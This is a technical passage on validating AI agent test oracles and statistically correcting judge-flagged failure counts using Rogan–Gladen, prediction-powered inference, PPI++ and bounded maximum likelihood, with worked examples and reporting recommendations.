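| LogicHunter | Four investigations that must agree | Framework developers reviewed 40 bug reports | 75% confirmed | Tests that passed |

The shares can't be used to rank the systems, because the checks measured different things. ToolEmu's reviewers judged whether a failure could happen in reality, while LogicHunter's share came from developers deciding whether their own code needed fixing. ProbeAgent's manual audit is more like these checks than its 95% figure is, but it examined environments, not individual failures.

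### Validation by related models

Much of the evidence for ProbeAgent comes from one model. GPT-5.6 Sol builds the tests, reviews them, explains the failures and writes the descriptions used to group them. It was also one of the models tested. Huang and colleagues use separate sessions for building and reviewing, which keeps the builder's reasoning out of the review. But if the model misunderstands a type of instruction, it may write a faulty checker in one session and approve it in the other.

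The same concern applies to the 88.5% agreement that Huang and colleagues report for descriptions of new failures. GPT-5.6 Sol both matches each failure to a description and compares it with an earlier failure matched to the same description. The percentage excludes failures that match no description. The result mostly measures whether the model is consistent with itself, so the smaller study with two human readers is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

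A reviewing model can approve changes that make an agent worse. Wahi's records include 13 automatic rejections or reversals from about 50 rounds of optimization. In six of these, the reviewing model had accepted a change that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer had read the proposed text but could not see how the agent would behave with it. A model that reviews a checker's code without running alternative solutions has the same limitation.

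Labels treated as human can also come partly from a model. In Wahi's code-rating benchmark, engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labeled the other 39. Agreement with the full set is therefore partly agreement between models, all from one family. LogicHunter is less exposed to this problem because DeepSeek-V3 writes its tests, GPT-5-mini investigates the failures, and the frameworks' developers decide whether to accept the reports.

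## Correcting reported failure counts

If an oracle flags 240 of 1,000 runs as failures, some of those flags are probably wrong, and it has probably missed other failures. To estimate the true number, developers can adjust the count using the oracle's error rates or have people check a random sample of runs from the search. Checking a sample is usually safer because an oracle may make more mistakes on runs that a search selected than on ordinary ones.

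### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The standard adjustment comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the share of runs that the oracle flags. It consists of flagged true failures and wrongly flagged correct runs, as in the precision formula:

p = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for the base rate π gives the estimator:

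π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.24. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimated failure rate is 0.14/0.7 = 0.20, or 200 true failures in 1,000 runs. The oracle caught 160 of them, missed 40, and wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 correct runs.

If the specificity of 0.9 came from ordinary benchmark runs but is only 0.8 on the runs this search selected, the same 240 flags imply 0.04/0.6 = 0.067, or 67 true failures. If specificity fell to 0.76, all 240 flags could be false. The flag count is the same in each case, so developers cannot tell from it that the error rates have changed. They therefore need to check error rates measured elsewhere against the search's own output before using them.

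An F1 score, such as the one Sorokin and colleagues report for STELLAR's judge, is not enough for this correction because judges with the same F1 can have different specificities. On a validation set with equal numbers of failures and correct runs, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 has an F1 of 0.8, and so does a judge that catches two thirds of the failures and never flags a correct run. If 240 of 1,000 runs are flagged, the corrected count is 67 failures for the first judge and 360 for the second.

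A count of zero failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate if the judge is insensitive. Suppose a judge never flags a correct run and flags none of 100 runs. The true failure rate is probably below about 3% if the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, but could be as high as 15% if its sensitivity is 0.2. In the coffee-ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the final verdict ignored the quality of the conversation, so its count of zero put no upper limit on the rate of quality defects. They also calculate that if such a system reported a 10% failure rate and its judge had a sensitivity of about 0.2, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity, which they had not measured.

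### How uncertain the corrected count is

People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labeled calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate. For n judged runs and a calibration set with m₁ true failures and m₀ correct runs, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

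With 100 labeled failures and 100 labeled correct runs, the estimate of 200 has a 95% interval of about 120 to 280. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because most of the runs are correct. Labeling 150 correct runs and 50 failures instead would narrow the interval to about 126 to 274.

The correction divides by Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that flags failures and correct runs equally often. When J is close to 0, a small error in the measured rates can change the estimate greatly.

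### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the same kind of runs. Let p_L be the share of the labeled runs that the judge flags, and y_L the share that people consider failures. The estimate is

π = p − (p_L − y_L)

Suppose people label 100 more runs from the search and find 21 failures, while the judge flags 26. The judge overcounts by five percentage points, so PPI lowers the original 24% to 19%.

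A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts receive:

π = y_L + λ(p − p_L)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that minimizes the variance for n judged and m labeled runs:

λ = [n/(n + m)] × π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)]

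With the error rates from the first example, λ is about 0.56 and the estimate is 19.9%. A worse judge has a smaller J and therefore a smaller λ, so PPI++ relies more on the human labels. Its uncertainty then approaches that of an estimate from the human labels alone, whereas the uncertainty of the Rogan–Gladen estimate keeps growing.

PPI and PPI++ assume that the labeled runs are a random sample from the population being estimated. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use a calibration set with a different base rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations. For example, suppose half of the calibration runs are failures and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.8 and 0.9. The judge flags 45% of these runs, an undercount of five points. If it flags 24% of the search's runs, PPI would raise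 that estimate to 29%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the true rate of 20%. If the search has also lowered the judge's specificity, both methods give wrong answers.

### Maximum likelihood with limits on the judge

Another approach estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the data most likely. Let n₁₁ be the number of labeled failures the judge flagged and n₁₀ the number it missed. Let n₀₁ be the number of correct labeled runs it flagged and n₀₀ the number it passed. Among the unlabeled runs, it flagged u₁ and passed u₀. With φ = 1 − Sp, the log-likelihood is

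n₁₁ log(πSe) + n₁₀ log(π(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − π)φ) + n₀₀ log((1 − π)(1 − φ)) + u₁ log(p) + u₀ log(1 − p)

With few labels, the maximum can fall at implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict Se and φ to ranges calculated from the labeled runs, by default their 75% credible intervals. The ranges narrow as people label more runs. In tests involving toxic comments and unsafe answers, restricting the values lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Making separate estimates for groups of runs with different judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

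If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate will be biased, and more data will not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the false-failure rate matters most. At a base rate of 1%, a small mistake in the assumed false-failure rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity. A developer who applies limits from an ordinary benchmark to search output risks this bias.

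### Which estimator is most precise

Chen and colleagues prove that with large random samples and binary verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as unconstrained maximum likelihood. Both are more precise than PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. The published variance formulas give these intervals for the running example, with 1,000 judged runs, a true rate of 20% and 100 randomly chosen runs for people to label:

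| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20% ± 7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% ± 9.8 points |
| PPI | 20% ± 7.2 points |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 20% ± 6.1 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and correct runs, the correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged runs. They also show that if the judge is right less than about 85% of the time on both, the correction is never more precise.

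The differences were larger on real data. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and both judges did poorly (J between 0.14 and 0.46). With human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set, the average 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. In several cases, the intervals for the uncorrected rates never contained the true value. Lee and colleagues obtained Rogan–Gladen intervals of only 18 to 27 points on other comparisons from the same website, so the method's precision depends heavily on the judge and the data.

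Every method works poorly when the labeled sample contains almost no failures. If 1% of runs fail, a random sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate sensitivity, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is impossible without outside data.

### Sharing one calibration set between agents

Using the same judge error rates to correct every agent's failure count can widen a false difference between agents. Suppose two agents both fail on 20% of runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 for agent A and 0.85 for agent B, so it flags 24% of A's runs and 28% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 25.7% for B. The false difference grows from 4 points to 5.7 because the correction divides it by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 for A.

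*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same calibration for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Mistral Large was nearly useless at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) and somewhat better at judging Qwen's (J = 0.38).

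Calibrating separately for each model did not fully fix the problem. The separate Rogan–Gladen estimates were too uncertain to show which model was better. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval excluded the true difference. In mathematics, where the models were almost tied, the judge's J did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared correction wrongly found Qwen ahead. A check for different error rates can therefore reveal a problem with a shared correction, but finding no difference does not rule one out.

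Successive versions of one agent can also differ too much to share a calibration. Li compared 20 pairs of coding-agent configurations and found that reusing the judge's calibration from the older version raised the error in the estimated difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Researchers can instead label both versions' results on the same tasks. Adding the judge's verdicts to 80 such labeled tasks narrowed the interval for the estimated difference by only 5%, so most of the information for comparing similar agents came from the human labels.

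### Labeling the search's own results

The simplest way to correct a count of reported failures is to have people label a random sample of the flagged cases. If they confirm 30 of 50 cases drawn from the 240 flags, the estimated precision is 60%, and about 144 of the flags are true failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 111 to 174. This method doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It relies only on random selection and correct labels, so it remains valid even if the search has changed the judge's error rates.

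This sample cannot show how many failures the oracle missed. For that, people also have to label some of the 760 unflagged runs. If they find 5 failures among 100, the estimate is 38 missed failures, with an interval of about 16 to 85. The two samples together give

π = 0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.182

or about 182 failures in total. They also provide error rates for this particular search: a sensitivity of 144/182, or 79%, and a specificity of 722/818, or 88%.

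Many failures can still remain among the unflagged runs of a large search. If people label 100 of 9,400 unflagged runs and find no failures, as many as 280 could remain. They could label a larger share of the runs that narrowly passed, where missed failures are more likely. The calculation must then weight each group by its share of all the runs, or the total will be too high.

Reviewers should read the trajectory and the final state without seeing the oracle's verdict, because the verdict might influence them. A second reviewer is also useful. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers suspected 147 problems. A further check aimed at refuting each one confirmed 85, rejected 22, and neither confirmed nor rejected the other 40.

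### Comparing searches, agents and real use

Each search method needs its own sample of reported failures for people to check, because precision can differ between methods. Suppose method A reports 240 failures and people confirm 30 of the 50 they check, while method B reports 300 and people confirm 20 of 50. The estimates are 144 true failures for A and 120 for B, so A probably found more. Pooling the samples would give both methods a precision of 50% and put B ahead, 150 to 120. Even with separate samples, 50 checks per method are too few to establish which method found more, because the 95% interval for the difference of 24 runs from about −28 to 76.

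The same applies to agents, because an oracle's mistakes can favor one of them. Agent rankings changed after Chen's audit of τ-bench, for example. Searches can also bias the comparison, because they adapt to the agent they are testing. Agent A will probably do worse than agent B on candidates that a search found by testing A. A fairer comparison would run both agents on a common set of candidates, or run the same search on each with an equal budget.

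The intervals above describe one completed search. A search from a different random starting point might find different failures, and only repeating the search can show how much the results vary.

The 18.2% in the example also doesn't predict how often the agent will fail in use, because the search was designed to find difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own test conversations. Estimating a deployment failure rate requires a random sample of real use. In principle, developers could reweight the search's results if they knew how likely the search and real customers were to produce each candidate. They rarely know either probability, and reweighting cannot account for situations the search never covered.

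### Bounds when evidence is missing

Sometimes neither a person nor a program can decide whether a run failed, for example because nobody saved the final database. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, label completed runs "Evidence Pass", "Evidence Fail" or "Unknown", according to whether the stored records support the benchmark's claim of success, contradict it or leave it undecided. They then report bounds instead of a single score. For N runs with F established failures and U unknown ones, the failure rate lies between

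F/N and (F + U)/N

If people review 50 of 240 flagged cases and confirm 30, reject 12 and cannot decide 8, the precision in the sample is between 60% and 76%. Applying that range to all 240 flags gives 144 to 182 true failures. The range reflects only the undecided cases and leaves out sampling uncertainty, so it is not a confidence interval.

In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) tested how missing evidence affects a score by hiding parts of the records of 192 customer-service runs. With half of the records incomplete, 92 runs could be confirmed as successes and 4 as failures, so the success rate was between 47.9% and 97.9%. Leaving out the unknown runs would have given 95.8%. When Gao hid required information from all 192 records, the original checker marked every run as failed, although the agents' behavior had not changed.

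Bounds of this kind assume that each unknown run either passed or failed. In another of Gao's tests, the agent asked a necessary question and never got an answer, so the task did not define a correct outcome. More records would not settle whether that run passed, and it is better to report it separately.

Keeping more evidence narrows the bounds on the failure count. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that removing screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one AI reviewer, Codex, and 13 by another, Claude, and roughly halved the number of wrongly rejected successes that either reviewer detected. Even complete records of the saved runs are not enough if other runs are missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore proposes that a testing platform keep enough evidence to recalculate its results and commit to a record that makes missing runs detectable.

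### Failing inputs and distinct defects

Even a perfectly corrected count of failing candidates can overstate how many different problems the agent has. The same difficulty arises in fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of generated inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) points out that many inputs can trigger the same bug, so a tool that finds more crashes than another may not find more bugs. In the experiments for *FuzzerAid* (2022), some bugs produced more than 2,000 crashes in two hours and others produced fewer than 100.

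In conventional software, developers can group crashes by fixing a bug and checking which inputs no longer crash the program. This rarely works as cleanly for agents, because changing a prompt to fix one failure may alter the agent's behavior elsewhere. But if the cause is a faulty tool or an unclear policy, developers can fix it and rerun the confirmed failures several times. If 100 of 144 failures no longer occur, those 100 probably shared that cause.

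### What a report should state

Eight of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Fiedler recommends that evaluations using a judge report its measured error rates, the calibration method and what the confidence intervals cover. For a failure search, a report should state:

- how many candidates the search ran, how many the oracle flagged, and how many runs crashed or had no verdict;
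- whether one "failure" means a run, a candidate or a distinct defect;
- which oracle, version and threshold produced the verdicts, and whether the same oracle guided the search;
- how many flagged and unflagged cases people labeled, how they chose them, and how often reviewers disagreed;
- the raw and corrected counts, the correction method, and the confidence interval with the sources of uncertainty it includes;
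- separate error rates for each agent and search method in a comparison;
- the number of undecided cases and the resulting bounds;
- which population the failure rate describes;
- where others can find the trajectories and final states.
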